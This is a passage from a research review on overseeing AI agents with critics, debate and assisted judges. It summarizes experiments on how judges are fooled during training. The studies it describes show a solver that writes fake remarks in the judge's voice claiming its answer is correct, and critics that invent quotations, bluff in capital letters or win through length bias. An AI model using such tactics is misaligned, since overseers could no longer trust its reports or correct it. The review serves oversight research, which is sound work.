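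Limited time affects how well experts review as well as how much they can review. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years. They also describe a project in which a model trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to summarize articles by copying their opening sentences. The project's researchers blamed labellers who, under time pressure, had treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. An engineer who cuts each review from 20 minutes to 10 can audit twice as many steps, but if hurrying makes them miss half of the misleading ones, they are no more likely to catch the agent.

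## Whether critiques and debate help a judge of fixed outputs

Researchers can run an easier test before training an agent against an assisted judge. They collect finished answers whose correctness they know, show them to a judge with and without help, and count how often the judge is right. No model is trained on the verdicts, so the answers stay fixed.

A test on fixed outputs measures a judge's errors on ordinary outputs, whereas training moves an agent towards the outputs that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge with a critic is right about 950 of 1,000 code changes, and most of the 50 mistakes are approvals of changes that silently discard bad data. Once an agent learns to discard bad data, the same judge and critic will be wrong most of the time. High accuracy on fixed outputs therefore doesn't show that an aid will keep the judge accurate during training. Low accuracy is a clearer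 warning, but it isn't conclusive, because Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the key benefit of debate emerged only over the course of training.

### Flaws found and flaws invented

In an early test at OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) trained language models to criticize summaries by imitating human-written critiques. People looking for flaws in a summary found about 50% more of them when they could read the model's critiques. The critiques helped with both accidental flaws and flaws that people had planted to mislead the reader. Larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticize. The researchers also saw signs that models recognized flaws they didn't mention, which is a concern when a copy of the agent is used as the critic.

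OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to critique code, using examples in which people had inserted bugs and described them (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

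An invented flaw can stop a good step from being approved, as the objection about thousands separators did in the payment example. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a critic's training reward can encourage such objections. One model answers a mathematics question, a critic comments, and the first model revises its answer. One version of the reward gave the critic 1 when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and nothing when the revised answer was wrong. The critic got better at correcting wrong answers, but it kept leading the other model to abandon right ones. Two other versions, which rewarded a correct final answer or an improvement, produced a critic that mostly encouraged the model to keep its answer.

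In all three versions, the critic learned to recognize either right answers or wrong ones and got worse at recognizing the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore first rewarded the critic only for correctly classifying answers as right or wrong, and kept that reward when they began to reward successful revisions. This fixed the problem, but it requires an answer key, and there is none for forecasts of a step's usefulness.

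A critic may help even when it is weaker than the model it criticizes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model commented on a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the small model alone solved 40% and the large one 71.7%. With the small model's critiques, the large model solved 75%, or two more problems. Its success rate rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following detailed instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions.

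Only the assisted model had a second attempt at each answer, so revision alone may explain part of these gains. A further experiment shows that the content of the critique also matters. Jin and colleagues let the large model answer each science question 16 times and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. The model solved 83.8% of questions without critiques and 90.4% with a fresh critique of each answer. They then gave all 16 answers to a question the same critique, choosing one that had previously turned a right answer wrong where possible. The gain disappeared, and the model solved 83.3%.

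### Critics that interrupt an agent at work

Criticizing an agent halfway through a job is harder than criticizing a finished answer, because an odd-looking step may be sensible preparation for the next one. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a critic that reviews a coding agent's work every few turns, and also when the agent repeats itself, hits errors or claims to be finished. In most reviews, the critic lets the agent continue. Otherwise it writes a note about a single problem, with the evidence, a correction, and a condition for counting the problem as solved. A separate call to the same model then audits the note and can block it. The critic cannot run code itself.

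In one case, an agent ran existing tests, which passed, but none covered what should happen when a certain folder was missing. The critic pointed this out and supplied a short check, and the agent added the missing code. The passing test in the payment import had a similar gap.

The table gives the share of tasks that one agent, Qwen3.8-27B, completed on three sets of programming tasks, averaged over three runs. The critic was GPT-5.6 Sol.

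| Task set | No critic | Critic without audits | Critic with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

Without the audits, the critic lost about two thirds of its benefit on the first set and half on the third. On SWE-Bench Pro, the effect of removing them was smaller than the variation between runs. Mei and colleagues think the audits helped by blocking harmful notes, which suggests that even a strong critic raises many objections that should be withheld.

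Mei and colleagues also compared the tasks that the critic rescued, which the agent never completed without it, with those it spoiled, which the agent had always completed without it. Across the four agents they tested, the critic rescued more of the stronger agents' failures but also spoiled more of their successes. The weaker agents rarely lost a task to bad advice. They suggest that stronger agents act on feedback more readily, whether it is right or wrong.

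An example with invented rates shows why this matters as agents improve. If an agent completes 25 of 100 tasks, a critic that rescues 20% of its failures adds 15 completed tasks, and spoiling 2% of its successes loses at most one. A stronger agent that completes 80 tasks has only 20 failures, so rescuing 30% of them adds six tasks, and spoiling 7.5% of its successes would cancel that gain. The critic therefore has to become more accurate as the agent does, because there are more successes to spoil. In Mei and colleagues' tests, the critic still did more good than harm for every agent.

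An agent can also serve as its own critic, with mixed results. On DeepSWE, self-criticism raised the success rates of the two strongest agents by 6.2 percentage points each, so they apparently had useful knowledge that they weren't applying. The weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, completed no DeepSWE task with any critic. On the other two sets, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism and at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's, probably because it had the same blind spots in both roles.

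*Opera* measures whether the agent completes its task, not whether an overseer scores its steps correctly. An agent can test a doubtful objection before acting on it, but an overseer who only reads has to decide whether to believe it without testing it. *Opera* is still the closest of the critique and debate experiments described here to scoring an agent's steps, because its critic has to assess unfinished work without seeing how it turns out.

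### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Much of the early work on debate used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters had read the passage, but the judge had not.

In two studies by Parrish and colleagues (2022), human judges chose the right answer about as often with arguments written by other people as without them. In the first study each side made one argument, and in the second each side could also answer the other. Judges in the first study did better, though, when they received short extracts that somebody had picked from the passage.

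*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reports a better result with longer debates between people. Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after consultancy, the baseline in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. The advantage depended on skilled debaters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that debate was effective in that study when people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

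In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate using a passage that the judges could not see. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further, which supports the hope that persuasive skill helps the side arguing for the truth more than the other side.

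These are the largest gains in the literature, but they may come more from information than from argument. A judge who hasn't read a story learns a lot from any accurate quotation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can see the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from checking the answer better.

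An overseer of a coding agent is sometimes in the same position, because the agent may have read fifty files while the overseer opens only two. In the payment example, the bank's documentation was the hidden passage, and a debate that quotes the right line from it could help for the same reason as in the reading tests. However, no file states how useful a code change will be to the rest of a job, whereas a QuALITY passage contains the answer to the question.

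### Judges who can see everything

Debate helps much less reliably when the debaters have no text to quote that is hidden from the judge. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had strong language models debate in front of weaker ones on reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for an assigned answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on reading tasks with a hidden text, but results were mixed on the others. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, says in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this work found no positive results for debate on closed-book exam questions, which he found a little disappointing.

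Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and model judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Each judge picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards, with the first answer serving as the baseline. Neither debater had a source the judge lacked, though both knew more about the subjects than most human judges did.

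After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A different group's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. This comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who stopped trusting a false belief and then guessed would have produced about half of the gain. But another group, whose members read a debate before discussing it, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. Accuracy across both debate groups was about 61% after the debate, so people did somewhat better than chance after reading one.

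Human judges also had some idea of when they were right. When they reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75% of the time. A designer could use such ratings to decide when to call an expert, but only 27.6% of judgements reached that level, so the expert would have to review nearly three quarters of the cases.

The AI judges mostly knew the answers already. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe.

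| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. These judges could learn little from a true argument but could be misled by a persuasive false one, so the results don't show how debate would affect an AI judge that starts out ignorant. Carro and colleagues tried to create such judges by instructing half of them to hold a false belief. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 still didn't benefit from debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50% to 60%. However, a judge instructed to hold a belief may respond to debate differently from one that actually holds it.

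The same experiments tested panels of judges. When people read the debate separately and then voted, the panel's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy beyond the gain from reading it. Discussion was risky for AI judges because they tended to side with the majority. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. With seven judges drawn from different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion helped. These results favour having the approvers in an ensemble score each step independently, unless they are different enough to correct one another.

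### An adviser who has to defend a wrong answer

How good debate looks also depends on the alternative. In the usual consultancy experiment, the researchers tell the adviser which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. Suppose a judge believes the adviser 80% of the time, whatever the adviser argues for. The judge's accuracy is then

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%.

Now suppose the adviser chooses the answer and chooses correctly 75% of the time. The same gullible judge reaches

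0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%.

If a judge is right 60% of the time after a debate, debate does better than the first kind of consultancy and worse than the second. On some tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy but did not beat a judge working alone. One possible reason for such a result is that forced consultancy makes judges less accurate than they would be with no advice.

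The second kind, open consultancy, is closer to the ordinary situation of an overseer who reads a coding agent's change together with the agent's own description of it, because nobody assigned the agent a bad change to defend. The forced version is still useful as a stress test, since an agent in training may learn to defend bad steps as confidently as good ones. Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose their side, and found that debate convinced judges of the wrong answer less often than consultancy did.

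### A critic who is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline and hid nothing from the judge. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic reads the solution and states whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Judging a finished program is much more like scoring an agent's code change than answering questions about a story is, although these programs are self-contained and no later work depends on them.

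The researchers measured judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for incorrect solutions combines the share of them that the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it calls a solution incorrect. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for correct solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it finds none of the incorrect ones. Macro-F1 is therefore a suitable measure for an overseer whose main fault is approving too much.

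In the table, "solved alone" is the share of problems that the debating model and the judge could each solve on their own. The gain is the macro-F1 under debate minus the macro-F1 under open consultancy, in percentage points. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

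| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
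| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by comparing the critic's skill at recognizing correct solutions with that of a judge who sees only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the first three pairs and no better in the last two. The debating model could solve more problems than the judge in all five pairs, so that advantage doesn't explain the split. In the last two pairs, the judges also checked less for themselves after a critic had spoken and tended to summarize each side's claims. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but their explanation suggests running an easy test before training, to see whether the critic judges the agent's steps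 better than the overseer does.

Where debate helped, judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critics seldom invented flaws and mostly erred by approving bad solutions, perhaps because they were free to agree with the proposer.

Rebuttals made no difference to these judges' accuracy. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's opening statement, judges in the first three pairs reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A full debate needs more model calls than a single critique, so this evidence favors the single critique for scoring fixed outputs. Rebuttals may matter more when the critic has learned to attack good work.

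In the same three pairs, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's own. The judge may have checked the critic's reasons and found them sound. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a related write-up of such experiments, suggests instead that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" a critic who is better at the task. The high rates of checking in the table are evidence against this, but a judge can write out a derivation and still base its verdict on the critic's opinion.

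Whether the judge copies the critic or checks the critique itself matters for approval gaming. If the judge copies, an agent only has to fool the critic and the judge adds no protection, but if the judge really checks, the agent has to find a step that misleads both. Accuracy on fixed outputs can be the same in either case. An experimenter could tell the two apart by giving the judge false critiques written to sound convincing and counting how many it rejects.

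### Selecting answers with the judge's score

Another experiment adds some of the optimization pressure of training without training a model. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal mathematical proof and grid puzzles. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored them. The researchers then examined how often the highest-scoring of n randomly drawn solutions would be correct.

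They could calculate this without drawing any more solutions. If the N solutions are ranked by score from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), the chance of selecting the one with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above r, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. With 50 solutions, the top-scoring one wins 18% of the time with ten draws and 33% with twenty. Raising n therefore simulates harder training against the judge. With the ranking reversed, the same formula can select the critique that hurts a solution most.

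On the programming problems, when solutions were selected by the unaided judge's score, the chosen solutions convinced the judge more often but were correct less often as n grew. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic on the programming problems lowered the judge's scores but made the chosen solutions more accurate, and adding a rebuttal increased accuracy further. Giving the solver extra thinking time equal to the length of the debate did not improve accuracy as much. In formal proof, a critic also helped, but a rebuttal reduced accuracy, and extra thinking time helped more than the debate.

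Searching for the most damaging critique was not clearly better than using an ordinary one. The researchers don't consider this settled, because they had too few problems to detect a small effect and may not have searched hard enough to require a better critic. They had also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. As a result, critics often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge was suspicious. An overseer might likewise discount a critic's sound objection after reading several unsound ones.

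Selection of this kind treats each problem separately, while RL also applies what worked on one problem to later ones. Arcadia Alignment warns that RL training may therefore favour tricks that fool the judge on every problem, and their method cannot detect such tricks.

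## Training experiments with a debate-assisted judge

At Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues used RL to train a language model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The trained model learned to write remarks into its solutions in the voice of the judge or an opponent, saying that the answer was correct, and this worked on almost every problem. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60% nearly all did. When a critic attacked the solutions during training, the model didn't develop this habit and its answers stayed more accurate, but the critic also learned to mislead the judge.

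Each episode in this experiment is a single answer to a single problem, with no later rewards, so ordinary RL and myopic training are the same. The judge's verdict is the approval, and there is no separate instant reward for solving the problem, so any hacking of the judge is approval gaming. Farquhar and colleagues justify MONA partly by saying that single-step reward hacking is easier to address than multi-step reward hacking, and this experiment tests how easy it is to address.

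### One model in two roles

The solver, Alice, and the critic, Bob, are the same model with different instructions, and it is trained in both roles. The model is comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. The problems resemble those of a well-known American school competition, and the judge solves about 66% of them on its own. Alice starts slightly below that level and soon surpasses it. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

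Alice and Bob each reason in private and then write a response that the others can see. The judge reads the exchange eight times and votes each time on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour her, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Averaging the votes reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but all eight votes come from one model and share its biases.

For each problem, the training algorithm picks one turn at random. It generates any earlier turns once, then generates several versions of the chosen turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Training makes the higher-reward versions more likely. When the debate consists of a solution and a critique, about half of each batch therefore trains Alice and half trains Bob.

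The researchers compared these debates with two simpler setups. In the baseline, the judge scores Alice's solution without a critique. In the other, an automatic check against the right answer sets Alice's reward. This second setup shows roughly the best result training could achieve.

### Measuring how well the judge tracks the truth

Rising reward can mean that Alice is solving more problems or that she is fooling the judge more often. To tell these apart, Brown-Cohen and Kenton tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts say nothing about correctness. The formula is

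MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the correct answers it rejects. The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in this number during training.

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct.

| State of the judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
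|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 650 of 700 | 100 of 300 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Alice has learned to fool it | 690 of 700 | 250 of 300 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Bob has learned to fool it | 200 of 700 | 20 of 300 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The MCC falls whichever debater is misleading the judge, while Alice's reward rises in one case and falls in the other.

### What Alice learned with and without a critic

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy soon peaked and declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The judge also became less careful. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated Alice's steps.

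In one late example, a boss adds nine letters one at a time to the top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. Before lunch, the secretary says that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and gets 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may be typed at any point after lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all cases gives 704. Alice then claims that Bob could find no flaws, although Bob took no part in the baseline, and that the judge agreed. She ends by repeating that the answer should be rewarded, and the judge accepts it.

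With Bob as critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. She still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob often agreed with her early in training but rarely later. He used two strategies. He pointed out steps she had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and he quibbled about the wording of the problem, for example whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won him a majority of the votes.

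In one debate, Alice tried to minimize an expression by setting a variable to the lowest value her argument allowed. Bob explained in fewer than 100 words that no positive real numbers produce that value, and the judge correctly rejected her answer. In another, Bob falsely claimed that a correct solution contained a contradiction, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

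Irving and colleagues had worried that self-play might cycle, with debaters forgetting how to expose lies. To check for this, Brown-Cohen and Kenton matched saved versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. Neither improved consistently after that, and there was no clear cycling.

The baseline's ways of fooling the judge carried over easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, rewards for correct answers transferred much worse to new problems, but the drop was smaller for rewards from the judge. They suggest that a weakness in the judge may be exploitable on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach the model to fool it on others.

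### How much accuracy debate gained

Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the right answers set the reward. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. These figures pool three baseline runs and four debate runs, and only one run used the right answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is too confident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

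The choice of peak probably also favours debate. For each run, the researchers picked the point in training with the best results and reported the accuracy from those same results. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, which inflates the peak of a noisy, flat curve more than that of a precise, sharply peaked one. Debate's curve was flat for a long time, and it was also noisier, since the published intervals imply about 1,600 answers at each debate run's peak and 3,200 at each baseline run's. If the curse inflated debate's peak by one percentage point more than the baseline's, the true share of the gap would be about a quarter.

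Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider the plateau more important than the two points. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can easily train for too long. This makes a method that holds its accuracy more useful than one that briefly reaches a similar level.

### Less hacking, or less training

To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice therefore had less opportunity to learn how to hack, which may also partly explain the plateau and why debate looked more resistant to hacking.

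This effect could be large. If the runs have the same number of updates and learning is proportional to the learning rate, a complete debate run corresponds to the first quarter of a baseline run, or the first eighth if halving the batch also halves Alice's progress. In the baseline, impersonation reached 90% of solutions at 30% of training, later than either point. These proportions aren't exact, because many training algorithms rescale their updates and Bob's half of the batch also changes the shared model. Still, comparing the two methods at the same training step can mislead.

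The paper reports no baseline run at the lower learning rate. The closest thing to a control is a preliminary experiment in which Bob was a fixed model. Its results were similar to the baseline's or worse, so the researchers concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. If this experiment used the lower learning rate, its results are evidence against the idea that slow training alone explains the plateau, but the paper doesn't give the rate.

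Some evidence suggests that debate had a real effect. If debate only slowed training, Alice should have reached the same peak later, but the reported peak was higher. However, a lower learning rate can sometimes raise a peak by itself, and part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the peaks. The matches between saved versions also suggest that Alice had stopped improving well before the end of training, though at a low learning rate it is hard to tell whether a model has settled or is still changing slowly.

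The experiment shows that debate reduces hacking for a given number of training steps, but it does not show whether debate reduces hacking for a given amount of learning. A baseline trained with the lower learning rate and half-sized batches would largely settle this. The researchers could also plot the judge's MCC against how far each model has moved from its starting point, instead of against training steps.

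### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers also tested a weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and had to give its verdict in fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared the baseline, a debate with one critique, and a debate in which Alice also answered the critique.

The judge's MCC was most stable and Alice was most accurate in the debate with a rebuttal, and the baseline did worst on both measures. With the rebuttal, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had with the standard judge and a single critique. Both debates probably used the reduced learning rate, which would make it less of a problem for comparing them. But adding a rebuttal cuts the share of training that goes to Alice's first solution from a half to a third, so their training still differs.

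In preliminary runs, rebuttals did not help the standard judge, which fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals made no difference to judges of fixed outputs. The handicapped judge needed a rebuttal more because Bob had learned to bluff. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and claimed she had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. Without a rebuttal, these bluffs easily swayed the judge.

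Alice, too, used capitals in her rebuttals, and she accused Bob of misrepresenting her. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics with the rebuttals than without them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call this a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but neither debater argued the way they had hoped.

### Models instructed to deceive

In another test, Alice was instructed to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and give a wrong final answer. At first she obeyed, though she sometimes revealed the instruction, as in one solution that included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and her peak accuracy was similar to that of an Alice with normal instructions.

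This happened in both the baseline and debate, so the judge's rewards were enough to override the instruction. Debate's advantage came later, when it again protected the judge better than the baseline did. The researchers think solving a problem was an easier way to win than disguising a wrong answer.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton also instructed Bob to mislead the handicapped judge by attacking correct answers and defending wrong ones. Training didn't stop Bob from inventing arithmetic errors or the judge from believing him, but Alice's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in debates with normal instructions. They describe the whole test as relatively mild. A model can drop an instruction that lowers its reward more easily than it might drop a habit or aim it acquired in earlier training.

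### When the critic wins by length

Bob's critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and he lost reward in proportion to any excess. In preliminary experiments without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

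If the critic nearly always wins, correct and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, so training does little to favor the correct ones. Any remaining differences in reward may depend on something other than correctness.

A critic that merely wins too often may do much less damage. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. Most of its verdicts on correct answers are mistaken, but it still accepts correct answers five times as often as wrong ones, so training still pushes Alice in the right direction. This may explain why she kept improving even when Bob lied. The MCC alone is therefore not enough to measure how much harm hacking does. When Alice fools the judge, her wrong answers can be rewarded as much as her correct ones, which removes her incentive to solve the problem.

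In concurrent experiments that Brown-Cohen and Kenton discuss, Wells and colleagues also saw answers improve while judging got worse. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on an easier set of competition problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver became more accurate, while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the starting model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or pieces of words.

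Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider their harder problems and unrestricted reasoning more realistic. Those differences don't fully explain why the judge held up in one project and got worse in the other, because Bob also hacked the judge on the harder problems until he had a word limit. The projects used different models, judges and problems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. Carro and colleagues, who review both projects, still describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

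Word limits have drawbacks. Even at 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable. A tight limit leaves less room to explain a subtle error. In the payment example, 50 words are enough to say that the third line discards the row with 19,50, but they might not be enough to explain a fault that appears only when two scheduled jobs run in a particular order.

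Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding critics for checkable objections rather than for disagreement in general. In their study, useful objections to a program gave an input on which it failed, or traced the code against the task description. A judge can test such an objection no matter how emphatically it is worded. But the judge has to do the checking, because if it rewards anything that looks like a concrete example, the critic can learn to make examples up, as Bob did with quotations.

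### A critic trained on the right answers

To test whether Bob could do better, the researchers gave him fixed solutions and used the right answers to train him in two ways. He learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

Bob could therefore learn to recognize many errors that he had trouble explaining to the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too random to learn from, or that the judge may be too reluctant to change its first opinion. Either problem would limit how much any critic can help. Developers can't avoid these problems by using Bob's classifications as the reward, because training him to classify requires the right answers, and if they had those, they wouldn't need a judge.

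The task also differed from a normal debate, where Bob gains only by attacking, because he had to support correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues mathematically that learning can be worse when debaters compete than when they cooperate. It also finds that a slightly unreliable judge can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy in learning through debate. A cooperative critic would have less reason to bluff, but also less reason to look for faults that the solver benefits from hiding.

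Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than the baseline, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This preliminary test had no critic, so it is weak evidence about a full debate between two proposals, but it suggests that comparison alone won't protect an overseer. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and hacking eventually became worse. The researchers speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

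### Earlier training and a different protocol

Earlier researchers trained models to argue well, not to propose good answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used reading questions from QuALITY. They assigned each debater one of two answers, so half the time a debater had to defend the wrong one. They trained the debaters with a form of direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, instead of ordinary RL. Judges became more accurate after this training. But because the debaters didn't choose their answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate trains a model to give better ones.

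Early results are less encouraging for prover-estimator debate, in which a critic gives probabilities for sub-claims. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), used it to train language models on long-text reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they present the result as a case of misaligned incentives. Even if a protocol has good properties at its theoretical optimum, RL may not find that optimum.

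### What a mathematics answer leaves out

The final answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong as soon as Alice writes it down, but approval under MONA is a forecast, so the judge may have no way to settle an objection. Bob's quibbles about wording rarely won because the judge could usually see that they didn't matter. A critic can object to almost any step by pointing to something that could happen later, such as another change in the bank's format, so training might favour these objections much more than it favoured Bob's quibbles.

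The standard judge also had an unusual advantage because it could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. An overseer of a long software project may be unable to do a comparable share of the work. The handicapped judge's results, which were worse, may therefore be a better guide to that situation.

Judging mathematics was in one respect harder than judging code would be. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer. So even after Bob exposed a real flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. An overseer of a code change can instead lower the approval in proportion to how much a flaw matters.

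The version with a rebuttal isn't strictly a one-step task either, because Alice defends her own proposal. In a longer task, the agent would also face the same judge again. An experiment with only one answer per episode can't show whether MONA's restriction would still remove the incentive to influence later verdicts once debaters take part.

For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training with small models and estimating the truth with a stronger judge that the models never train against. For step-level approval, researchers could also let the agent finish the task after the judge scores a step, then use the outcome to measure the judge's errors, as long as they never use it as a reward.

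## Training and search experiments with approver ensembles

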